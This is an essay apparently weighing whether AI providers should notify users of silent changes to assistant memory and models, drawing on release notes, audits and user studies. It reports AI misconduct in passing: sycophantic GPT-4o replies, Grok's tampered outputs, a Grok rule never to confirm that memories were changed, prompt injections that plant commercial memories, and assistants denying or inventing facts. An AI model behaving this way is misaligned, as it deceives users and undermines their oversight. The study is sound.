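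Much of this would also apply to an assistant. A notice of Claude Code's pruning that followed the regulation would have had to describe the change in function, perhaps as "If you return after an hour, Claude will no longer see its earlier reasoning." Like a car update, a new memory system is a planned release with a date and someone at the company responsible for it.

Individual memory edits are harder to fit in, because an automatic process may make several a week for each of hundreds of millions of people. One rule in the regulation might help, since it allows a single message to cover several updates with similar content. A provider could similarly list a month's edits in one message. But chatbot users may be less likely than drivers to notice the message, because a driver can't use her car while it updates, whereas a chatbot rewrites its memory in the background while the user does something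 else.

### What AI providers publish

No comparable rule governs what AI providers must put in release notes, so each has developed its own habits. These are some of their larger memory changes.

| Memory change | Where the provider announced it | What the announcement covered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT draws on all past chats, 10 April 2025 | A post on X that day; a release note on 8 May | The post described the benefit in a sentence; the note added plans, regions and default settings |
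| ChatGPT ranks saved memories itself, 15 October 2025 | Release notes that day | How it ranks them, how to turn ranking off, and how to restore old versions |
| ChatGPT's memory replacement, 4 June 2026 | Release notes and a blog post that day, with a promised notice in the app | The purpose, the automatic updating and how to return to the old list |
| Claude's switch to separate memory topics, 2026 | A blog post and help pages | The new controls, the new rule for deleted chats and a deadline for exporting old memory |
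| Gemini learns from past chats, 13 August 2025 | Google's blog that day | That the setting is on by default, and how to turn it off |
| Grok remembers past chats, April 2025 | Posts on X | That users could see what Grok remembered and delete it |

OpenAI has clearly improved at announcing memory changes. In April 2025 it made what may have been the largest change to ChatGPT's memory up to that point, but that day's only release note is about the retirement of GPT-4. The closest thing to an official announcement that Willison could find was a post on X. The release notes didn't describe the change until 28 days later.

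By contrast, the entry for October 2025 is specific enough to be useful. It explains that ChatGPT keeps some memories "top of mind" and moves others to the background, taking into account how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the subject. The vegetarian mentioned her diet once, months ago, so that memory would rank low on both measures. A reader of the entry could have worked this out and raised the memory's priority by hand. The entry does not mention notifying users when a particular memory moves to the background.

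Anthropic's most unusual practice is publishing the system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps, which it has done since August 2024. The prompts are dated, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. When Claude 4 came out in May 2025, the published prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search. They also don't cover Claude Code, so someone who checked them in April 2026 would not have found the line that limited Claude Code's replies to 100 words.

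Google keeps a dated list of updates to the Gemini app, with a short "what" and "why" for each. The format suits readers who don't write software. But most entries concern new features and models, and Google does not publish a running record of Gemini's system prompt alongside them.

xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025. It did so after someone made an unauthorised change that had Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. GitHub keeps every version, so readers can see which lines xAI added or removed. The Grok 3 prompt included an instruction about memory: the model was never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten one. That is worth knowing for a user who has just asked Grok to forget something, since she has to delete the memory herself.

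But the usefulness of a published prompt depends on how much of the model's input it covers. Grok's public prompt did not include everything the model received when it praised Hitler in July 2025. xAI traced the cause to an update in code upstream of the model, which had brought old instructions back into use.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers based mainly at Stanford University rate AI companies on 100 indicators, included a change log among them in its December 2025 edition. That indicator concerns the model, so a company could earn the point without publishing anything about changes to memory or the system prompt.

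### OpenAI's promise about subtle changes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

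In the post, OpenAI also admits that it did not "proactively announce" the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that day. A release note also mentioned subtle changes to how the model responded and a change to when it saved memories. But OpenAI didn't tell users anything that would have helped them recognise the problem, such as that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

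The note about the reversal mentions only the sycophancy. The reversal presumably also undid the change to saving memories, but a user would have had to guess.

OpenAI then promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations when it announced incremental updates. Later in the same post, OpenAI made a weaker commitment, saying it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. Willison (2025) took the promise as a sign that users would finally get release notes. Five weeks earlier, Willison (2025) had complained that the notes for another GPT-4o update amounted to a single tweet.

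OpenAI has done much of what it promised about reporting small changes. Ten days after the promise, its *Model Release Notes* recorded a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions that made it more likely to use the image tool when asked for a picture. A March 2026 entry described reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Before the promise, OpenAI might well have considered these changes too minor to mention.

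There have been lapses, however. On 6 June 2025, about a month after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The list has no earlier entry for that version, so users learned of the update only when OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

The clearest lapse came the following winter. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its Standard and Light settings, having observed that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI disclosed all of this on 4 February, 25 days after the change, when it restored Extended. It had known about the deliberate reductions from the start, though it could not have announced the mistake before finding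 it. Users who relied on the answers would see little difference between these reductions and an update to the model, though OpenAI might argue that thinking time is only a setting.

OpenAI has kept its promise about limitations less well. In June 2025 it listed known limitations for updates to voice and search, including possible drops in audio quality. But its release notes for the five updates it made to existing Instant models between January and June 2026 describe improvements and list no limitations.

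OpenAI has partly kept the promise. Its release notes are much fuller than they were in early 2025, and they now cover some very small changes. But the record may be worse than it looks, because both lapses came to light only when OpenAI reversed a change and explained why. If OpenAI never announced a subtle change that worked well enough to keep, readers of the release notes would have no way to know.

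## Whether silent changes weaken users' oversight

A user who never hears about a subtle change can still read the assistant's replies and correct the ones that are wrong. User oversight is this ability to notice, understand and correct what an assistant does on her behalf. Perhaps the most important argument for notice is that silent changes weaken it. The argument has five premises:

1. In everyday use, the user is often the only person who checks a reply.
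2. She decides how much to check from what she expects the assistant to know and do.
3. What the assistant remembers alters its replies in ways that matter.
4. An unannounced change makes her expectations wrong.
5. She cannot reliably find out about the change by herself.

If all five premises hold, a silent change leaves the vegetarian checking her dinner plans too little, or for the wrong things, with no hint that she should do anything differently. The evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others.

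### Who checks a reply

When a vegetarian asks an assistant for a dinner plan, nobody else reads it before she cooks from it. Other people are also unlikely to read the answer to a private question about a sore knee or a lost deposit. At work, a colleague or an editor may review what an assistant wrote, but they probably won't know what it was supposed to remember.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how people manage AI memory and concluded that dealing with inaccurate or unwelcome memories falls largely on users.

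Outside researchers do little routine checking for changes in AI models. Many study models through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that third parties leave even these models largely unmonitored for changes, because most tests cost too much to run regularly.

Providers do check, with far better tools than any user has. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's meal suggestions suit a vegetarian, and its automated monitoring caught the faulty version of o4-mini in less than a week. These checks presumably make bad changes rarer. But they measure averages over many conversations, so they don't show whether a particular recipe suggested to a vegetarian contains chicken stock. They also miss things, as Anthropic's tests did with Claude Code. The first premise therefore holds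 for most private use, as long as it refers to checking a particular reply and not to testing the product.

### How users decide what to check

Checking takes time, so it makes sense to check most where mistakes are likely. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how people learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. They hired online workers to play a game sorting boxes into defective and not defective, with advice from Marvin, a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For each box, the player could accept Marvin's answer or spend time working out the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working it out earned nothing.

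The true labels were random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. But Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. For example, Marvin might get every blue square wrong, and a player could learn that from the result she saw after each box.

The payments show how much this knowledge is worth. Over 100 boxes, a player who accepts everything earns nothing:

80 × $0.04 − 20 × $0.16 = $0

A player who has learned the pattern accepts the 80 safe boxes, works out the other 20, and earns $3.20. Players did learn, and they found it easier when the pattern was simple and consistent.

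The argument that silent changes weaken oversight assumes that users know when to trust the assistant. Many may have no clear idea, and some simply trust it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence. A user who accepts every answer exercises no oversight, so a silent change can't weaken it.

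The premise is more plausible for tasks that people repeat. The vegetarian might read her first few plans closely, find no meat, and stop reading the ingredients. Skipping them is a reasonable way to save effort, but it depends on ChatGPT still remembering her diet.

### Memory and flattering advice

When an assistant remembers a user's diet, the effect on its recipes is obvious, but memory can also affect advice in ways that are harder to see. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 American college students use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students asked it the questions they would normally ask an AI and sent an average of 90 messages each.

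The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions a student might plausibly ask and put them to five models, with and without information about the students. In one version, the model received a student's actual conversations. In another, it received a summary of those conversations, called a memory profile, and an instruction to personalise the reply.

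The test for sycophancy was lenient. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
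| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Adding a memory profile raised the rate at which Gemini sided with the user from about 30% to about 75%. In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations, though it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, a provider could make an assistant's advice noticeably more flattering by editing a line in the system prompt, without changing any user's stored memory.

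The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes. When a model could work out a student's politics from the conversations, its explanations moved closer to the student's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Users are badly placed to notice when an assistant is being sycophantic. Someone who asks whether she was wrong to skip her friend's birthday, and is told she wasn't, has little reason to check the answer and may even prefer it. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher quality.

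The researchers built the study's memory profiles themselves, so the results don't measure the memory of any commercial product. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. The result for GPT 5.1 also seriously challenges the third premise. GPT 5.1 was the newest model tested, and neither kind of information about the students changed its sycophancy significantly. Perhaps developers have since fixed a weakness that older models had. One model is too few to tell, and assistants now run on newer ones.

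The premise doesn't depend on sycophancy, however. If an assistant's memory loses a user's gluten allergy, its recipes could make the user ill. Outsiders also seem to think memory is worth influencing. According to CJR, Microsoft's security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons, which instructed assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. This shows only that companies tried to influence memory, not that they succeeded. Many memories also hardly matter. If ChatGPT's memory loses a user's favourite colour, she can go on using it as before.

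### When a better assistant leaves its user worse off

Halfway through the game's 150 boxes, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new Marvin made mistakes only on boxes that the old one had also got wrong. These players did better than people who received no update. For others, the new Marvin also made mistakes on boxes that the old one had got right, and these players did worse than they would have with the old version.

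Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the new Marvin gets 15 boxes in 100 wrong, and five of those are boxes that a player has learned to trust. She goes on accepting the same 80 boxes as before:

75 × $0.04 − 5 × $0.16 = $2.20

Marvin has improved, but she earns almost a third less than the $3.20 she was making. Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

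compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the score is 75 ÷ 80, or about 0.94, so even a fairly compatible update can do serious harm if mistakes have grave consequences. Real updates can score much lower. The researchers trained small models to predict things such as whether a hospital patient would die, then retrained them on more data. The retrained models were all more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest-scoring model was right in only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right.

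The same thing could happen with an assistant's memory. ChatGPT's 2026 memory system recalls more facts than the previous one, but OpenAI's overall scores don't show whether it also loses some facts that the old one kept. If it loses the vegetarian's diet, she is worse off, at least until she notices.

Players in the game did relearn Marvin's pattern, and their results became steady again. But they saw the right answer after every box, whereas nobody tells the vegetarian about the chicken stock. She may take much longer to recover, or never recover.

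The experiments are also from 2019, before ChatGPT, and Marvin was a simulation with a tidy pattern of mistakes. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to learn, so its users may have less useful knowledge to lose in an update, but they may also be slower to realise that their knowledge is out of date. A similar experiment with a language model would be needed to show which effect is larger. Bansal and colleagues varied the update but not whether players heard about it. Their result therefore supports the claim that a change can make expectations wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from silence or whether a notice would repair it.

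Later research suggests that users don't always adjust on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper about AI systems that learn from user feedback, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will keep checking as little as before.

Hatherley calls a related problem "update opacity". It occurs when even experts can't work out why a new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one to the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer version isn't necessarily right, and the doctor has no good way to choose between the two diagnoses.

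Human advisers also change their minds without telling anyone. A doctor may read a new study over the weekend and give different advice on Monday, and nobody thinks she should notify her patients first. Hatherley argues that human advisers differ from AI because they can explain why their advice has changed, small updates are less likely to change it drastically, and each adviser affects fewer decisions. The point about explanations is the weakest for chatbots, which will offer a reason for anything, whether or not it is the real one. Scale is a better reason, since a provider can alter advice for hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, while a doctor affects her own patients.

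### What users can find out by themselves

Users can't keep track of an assistant's memory just by remembering what they asked it to store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved-memory entries from 65 ChatGPT users. They were among 80 people who had requested copies of their ChatGPT data under European data-protection law and donated them for research. The researchers found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked.

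That figure is probably a little high. The researchers searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", so they could have missed a request like "keep in mind that I don't eat meat". The phrases they list are in English, although most participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the entries.

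The researchers judged that 84% of the memory entries came directly from what users had said, so a user who remembers her conversations could make a fair guess at what ChatGPT might have stored. But only about one in eleven of the 22,971 user messages in the conversations behind the entries led to an entry, so she would have more trouble guessing what it had actually stored. Some of the entries were important. About a third of the participants had health information in ChatGPT's memory.

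She could look at the memory page instead, but it may be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five assistants in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from diet to passport number, with unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. A program then posed as these people and mentioned the details in passing while asking each assistant for help with ordinary tasks.

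Next, the researchers deleted the chat histories but left the stored memory in place. They then looked for the details by opening the memory page, where there was one, by asking "What do you remember about me?", and by asking about each detail separately. The table shows how many of the 83 details they found with each method.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
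| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |

On average, the separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page and 19 points more than the general question, but they still missed some. For ChatGPT, the three methods together found 67 details, and a user who read only the memory page would have seen about half of them. Claude did best on this comparison because its memory page showed as many details as the separate questions revealed.

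The assistants sometimes produced the details even after the researchers had cleared both the chats and the memory and waited 48 hours. Averaged over the different kinds of prompt, ChatGPT did so in about 18% of its answers, Replika in 15%, Copilot in 10%, Gemini in 4% and Claude in 2%. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had seen something similar in July 2025, when assistants sometimes brought back memories that users had deleted.

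The audit used only two invented people and free accounts, and some of it is out of date. Gemini has since begun to offer a memory summary, and the free ChatGPT accounts may not yet have had the new memory system. The audit also measured what was hidden at one time rather than what changed. Still, a user who can't see that a detail is in memory won't see it disappear. The fifth premise seems right about most of these products as they were in the summer of 2026, though better memory pages and version histories could make it less true.

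### Detecting changes from outside

Researchers have become quite good at detecting changes to a model without the provider's help, but their methods depend on things a chatbot user doesn't have.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The response includes log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the method collects many of them and compares the averages from two periods. It then repeatedly shuffles the data from both periods together and splits it at random. If the real gap between the averages is larger than almost all of the gaps from shuffling, the model has probably changed.

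Checking one model every hour cost about 14 cents a year at the time. The team monitored 189 endpoints, each one company's connection to one model, for more than four months. It found 36 likely changes at six of the companies, which together had 147 endpoints. But the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, supplied them.

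*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to the minimum. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but a few leave two tokens almost exactly tied, so either one may appear. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing.

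A single prompt of this kind isn't enough. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all come out the same a quarter of the time by luck:

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

The researchers therefore used five prompts with three samples each. The chance that all five prompts give misleading results is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

In laboratory tests, the method ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next-best method of the same type did so about 61% of the time at a comparable cost. The team then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

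Both methods need samples from before the change, so a user can't start using them once she becomes suspicious. Other tests avoid this by comparing the service with an authentic copy of the model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) runs such a copy locally, which is possible only if the developer has released the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) also needs some local computing, but it could detect 10% model substitution with a few hundred requests that cost only cents. It met its false-alarm standard on all 26 honest endpoints in its trial.

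Even when a test correctly detects a change, it may not reveal what changed. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that adding a system message containing only a single space made one established test report a different model in three of five cases, although the weights were identical. This problem can arise in practice, because 44% of the 75 endpoints that *AgentProv* examined departed from the model's official conversation format, and some of them added hidden system prompts.

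None of this helps the vegetarian much, because the ChatGPT app doesn't let her set the temperature or read log probabilities, and she can't download the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that studying chatbots through their own interface is difficult and costly, and that an API isn't what their users encounter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work in which the same prompt got different replies from a bare model and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the sessions were personalised.

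Memory is also hard to audit because the assistants' APIs don't include long-term memory. Jarin and colleagues had to automate a web browser instead, and their audit took about 400 hours of running time. They had to leave out Grok because it blocked automated use. A change of model affects many people at once, so one researcher can detect it for all of them. But if ChatGPT drops the vegetarian's diet from its memory, anyone checking for the change could detect it only in her account.

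### Objections to the argument as a whole

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently even when its memory hasn't changed, partly because providers let the model choose at random among likely tokens, and partly because a server's other work can slightly alter its calculations. A critic might conclude that users have no stable expectations that a silent change could upset.

But users can still have expectations about how often something will happen. Suppose ChatGPT puts meat in one in twenty of the vegetarian's plans while it remembers her diet, and in one in two after it forgets. Skimming the plans is sensible before the change but unwise afterward. If anything, the variation between plans makes a change harder to notice. If the rate rose only to one plan in five, she would have about a 41% chance of seeing no meat in the next four plans (0.8⁴). If meat did appear, she could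 reasonably put it down to chance.

A better objection is that users already misunderstood the assistant before the change. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people often didn't fully understand what AI systems remember, how they recall it and how it affects their behaviour. Someone who never knew that ChatGPT had a memory can't lose an accurate understanding of it, and an unannounced change could make a mistaken belief true.

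This objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. The vegetarian doesn't need to understand retrieval or synthesised memory to know that her plans have been meat-free for months. She may rely only on that belief, and a silent change can make it false. Users who have never relied on anything in memory lose much less. So the argument is strongest when someone depends on a particular fact or behaviour and would find a mistake hard to spot. It gives little reason to tell every user about every edit.

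Finally, users can ask the assistant. In the audit, separate questions about single facts revealed more than any other method. But the general question, which people are more likely to ask, revealed only 5 of 83 details in Claude and 26 in ChatGPT. Answers to specific questions can also be wrong. In one example from Jarin and colleagues, Copilot denied having a person's date of birth when asked directly, then supplied it in response to a prompt designed to extract it.

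Users will find it even harder to learn what has changed by asking the model. It may have no record of what used to be in its context, and it may invent an answer, as ChatGPT probably did about the supposed update of 5 February 2025. The vegetarian would do better to ask before each new plan whether ChatGPT remembers her diet, but she could just as easily say in each request that she is vegetarian.

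## Whether notices would be read and used

If ChatGPT told the vegetarian that it had deleted her diet from its memory, she wouldn't need to mention her diet in every request. But the message would help only if she read it, understood what it meant for her dinner plans, and acted on it. People have often ignored notices in the past, so telling users about a change may not help them, even if they are harmed by not knowing.

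### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against compulsory notices in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). Lawmakers often respond to a problem by making businesses tell people more, as with loan documents, medical consent forms and privacy policies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this rarely works because it depends on too many people. Lawmakers must choose the right information, businesses must present it clearly, and the public must read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. Many people would rather take advice than study the facts and decide for themselves.

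A single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and even short ones add up and compete for a person's attention. The second problem is the bigger one for memory notices. "Your memory no longer includes your diet" takes a few seconds to read, but a vegetarian who gets this notice also gets messages from her bank, her phone and shops she has bought from.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think a useless disclosure can do harm. Disclosure is easy for lawmakers to require, so they may choose it over a stronger rule, and businesses can use it as an excuse. For example, a provider that had sent the vegetarian a notice could blame her for the chicken stock.

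Experiments suggest that many users would not read the notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (first circulated in 2016), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a made-up social network. About 74% chose a quick option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The researchers had also planted clauses in the terms of service, one of which required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed them.

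People seem to behave much the same way when shopping. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

### What repetition does to short messages

Those studies tested long legal texts, which are unlike a one-line memory notice. The danger with short messages is habituation, in which people respond less to a message the more often they see it.

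In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people notice new text in a dialog box they have seen repeatedly. With an ordinary box, people who had seen it many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it only a few times. Repetition had no such effect when people had to interact with the changed text before they could continue. But that design requires some effort from every user each time the box appears.

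Memory notices could easily have the same problem. If the vegetarian has dismissed forty boxes saying that ChatGPT had remembered something, she may well dismiss the notice that it has removed her diet from its memory.

People don't ignore all warnings, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. Design may not explain the whole gap, because the browsers' users and settings also differed, but the gap suggests that design can greatly affect whether people heed a warning.

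### Notices that need no reading

Ryan Calo, another law professor, replied to the sceptics in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012). He argued that they had mostly shown that written notices fail, and that lawmakers should try other kinds before giving up on notice. For example, a phone camera's shutter sound lets people nearby know that someone is taking a picture, and an artificial engine noise warns pedestrians of a quiet electric car. Calo calls this visceral notice, because people learn from experiencing the product itself. He also suggests showing people what a company knows about them instead of describing its data practices in general.

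An assistant could put a notice in its reply, where the user would read it when she needed it. When the vegetarian asks for a week of dinners, ChatGPT could begin, "I no longer have your dietary preferences, so this plan includes meat."

Once the diet is gone from memory, however, the model cannot detect that anything is missing. ChatGPT's software would have to keep a record that the user once had a dietary preference and pass it to the model when she asked about food. Keeping such a record seems harmless for a diet, but it would be unacceptable for something a user had deliberately deleted.

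A small study by Xu and colleagues offers some support for notices built into the product. Fifteen people tried two versions of an assistant, each with an ordinary memory page. One version also kept conversations on sensitive subjects out of memory and showed a banner above the message box that named the subject and explained what would happen to the conversation. Twelve people found this version's memory easier to understand.

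Participants using the ordinary version had to deal with information they didn't want remembered, but only three found the memory page by themselves. Seven just asked the chatbot to forget the information. One participant complained of getting "no notification" that something was gone, even after deleting it twice.

The study can't separate the effect of the banner from that of the automatic protection. Each session also lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people would still look at the banner after a month.

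### Messages that people read but that change little

People may read a notice without being affected by it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, and 97.8% of them remembered the label. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 points among those who didn't. A different disclosure, which told people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, did make the chatbot less persuasive.

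More specific wording doesn't always work either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people chatted with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

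A notice that the assistant has forgotten a user's diet might work better, because the user can fix the problem by restating the diet in one sentence. Someone who learns that a chatbot tends to flatter her still has to work out which parts of its advice to discount.

### What news of an update does to trust

Users need some help noticing updates. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using facial recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used one of two models for each. After each search except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

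Participants were right 48.87% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and participants could see the number of results when they made the comparison. But each search usually involved a new photograph, which may have hidden the difference.

The mistakes went both ways:

| What happened to the model | Participants who thought it had changed |
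|---|---|
| It changed | 57% |
| It stayed the same | 62% |

People therefore reported changes at least as often when nothing had changed as when something had. This suggests that notices could reassure users, but only if the provider reliably announces every change. Users who hear nothing can then stop wondering whether a bad reply means the product has changed.

But an update message can also make people trust a system more than they should. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged a simulated AI's attempts to identify shapes or animals, some familiar, such as a triangle or a dog, and others obscure or invented. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first stage, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third.

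Before the third stage, four groups received a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to improve, or reported that its model had been updated. A fifth group received no message. On a seven-point scale, trust fell during the bad stage from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. In the last stage, it rose most among people who had been told about a model update, and ended higher than before the mistakes. Their trust was about 0.7 points above that of the group that got no message, even though the AI was equally accurate for everyone.

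The message acknowledged that the AI had lost the participant's trust and ended with a hope of regaining it, so it was hardly neutral. Only 30 people in each task saw it. But many real announcements are also promotional. A vegetarian who reads that ChatGPT's memory is "smarter" may check her recipes less, just when the new system could have lost the record of her diet.

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who saw a detailed diagram of a chatbot's internal state came to trust the chatbot more, but they didn't become more confident that they could predict its behaviour.

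### Showing users what changed

Demonstrating a change to users may work better than announcing it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people trained a simulated character that moved around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They corrected its moves over five rounds, and the researchers produced an updated version after each round.

One group got only a text notice that the character had been updated. The other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and could reject the update. Some watched them on the board they had just used for training, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions differed most.

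Some updates made the character worse on average across many boards. People who had seen the starkest contrast made the right choice about these updates 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who had watched the familiar board. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so a provider that chose its notices by asking users which they liked could easily miss the more useful one.

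The experiment doesn't show how much a demonstration improves on a text notice, because people in the text group had no chance to refuse an update. Their characters' final scores averaged 8.11, compared with 9.77 for the group that saw the starkest contrast, but being unable to refuse updates may explain part of that difference.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that a diagram of a chatbot's changing internal state helped participants judge how its behaviour drifted during a conversation. Participants rated the chatbot on six traits before and after talking to it. The result is more encouraging than that of *Neural Transparency*, perhaps because the diagram showed a change over time.

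When a provider introduces a new memory system, it could answer one of the user's past requests twice, once with the old memory and once with the new, and show her both replies. It would have to choose a request where the replies differ in a way that matters to her. The vegetarian would learn much more from seeing two dinner plans, one of which includes chicken, than from reading a paragraph about better recall. This would be practical for an occasional planned change, but too expensive and tiresome for every edit.

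### When people want an assistant to mention its memory

Some users want to hear about memory even more often. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 AI companion users, eight of whom discussed memory in detail. One wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory. Others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored, which is closer to a memory page than a notice.

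None of the eight argued against being asked first, but several disliked reminders that came at the wrong time. One described a companion that kept returning to a painful experience after she had tried to move on. Another got an "are you okay?" two days after a low mood, while happily singing karaoke. Guo and colleagues point out that a request for permission can itself be an unwanted reminder. A message that an assistant has removed the details of someone's divorce would have the same problem.

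Interviewees also liked companions that used a memory without announcing it, for example by repeating a familiar gesture in a role-play. The interviews covered eight users of companion apps, so they can't show how many people want notices or whether someone using an assistant to plan dinners feels the same way. But they suggest that a single setting for everyone would suit some people badly.

### How often the messages would appear

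The vegetarian might welcome one message about her diet and resent a hundred about other things. The ChatGPT conversations that Dash and colleagues collected give some idea of the number. They found 2,050 memory updates in 1,058 conversations, which contained 22,971 turns, each made up of a user's message and the reply:

22,971 ÷ 2,050 ≈ 11.2 turns per update

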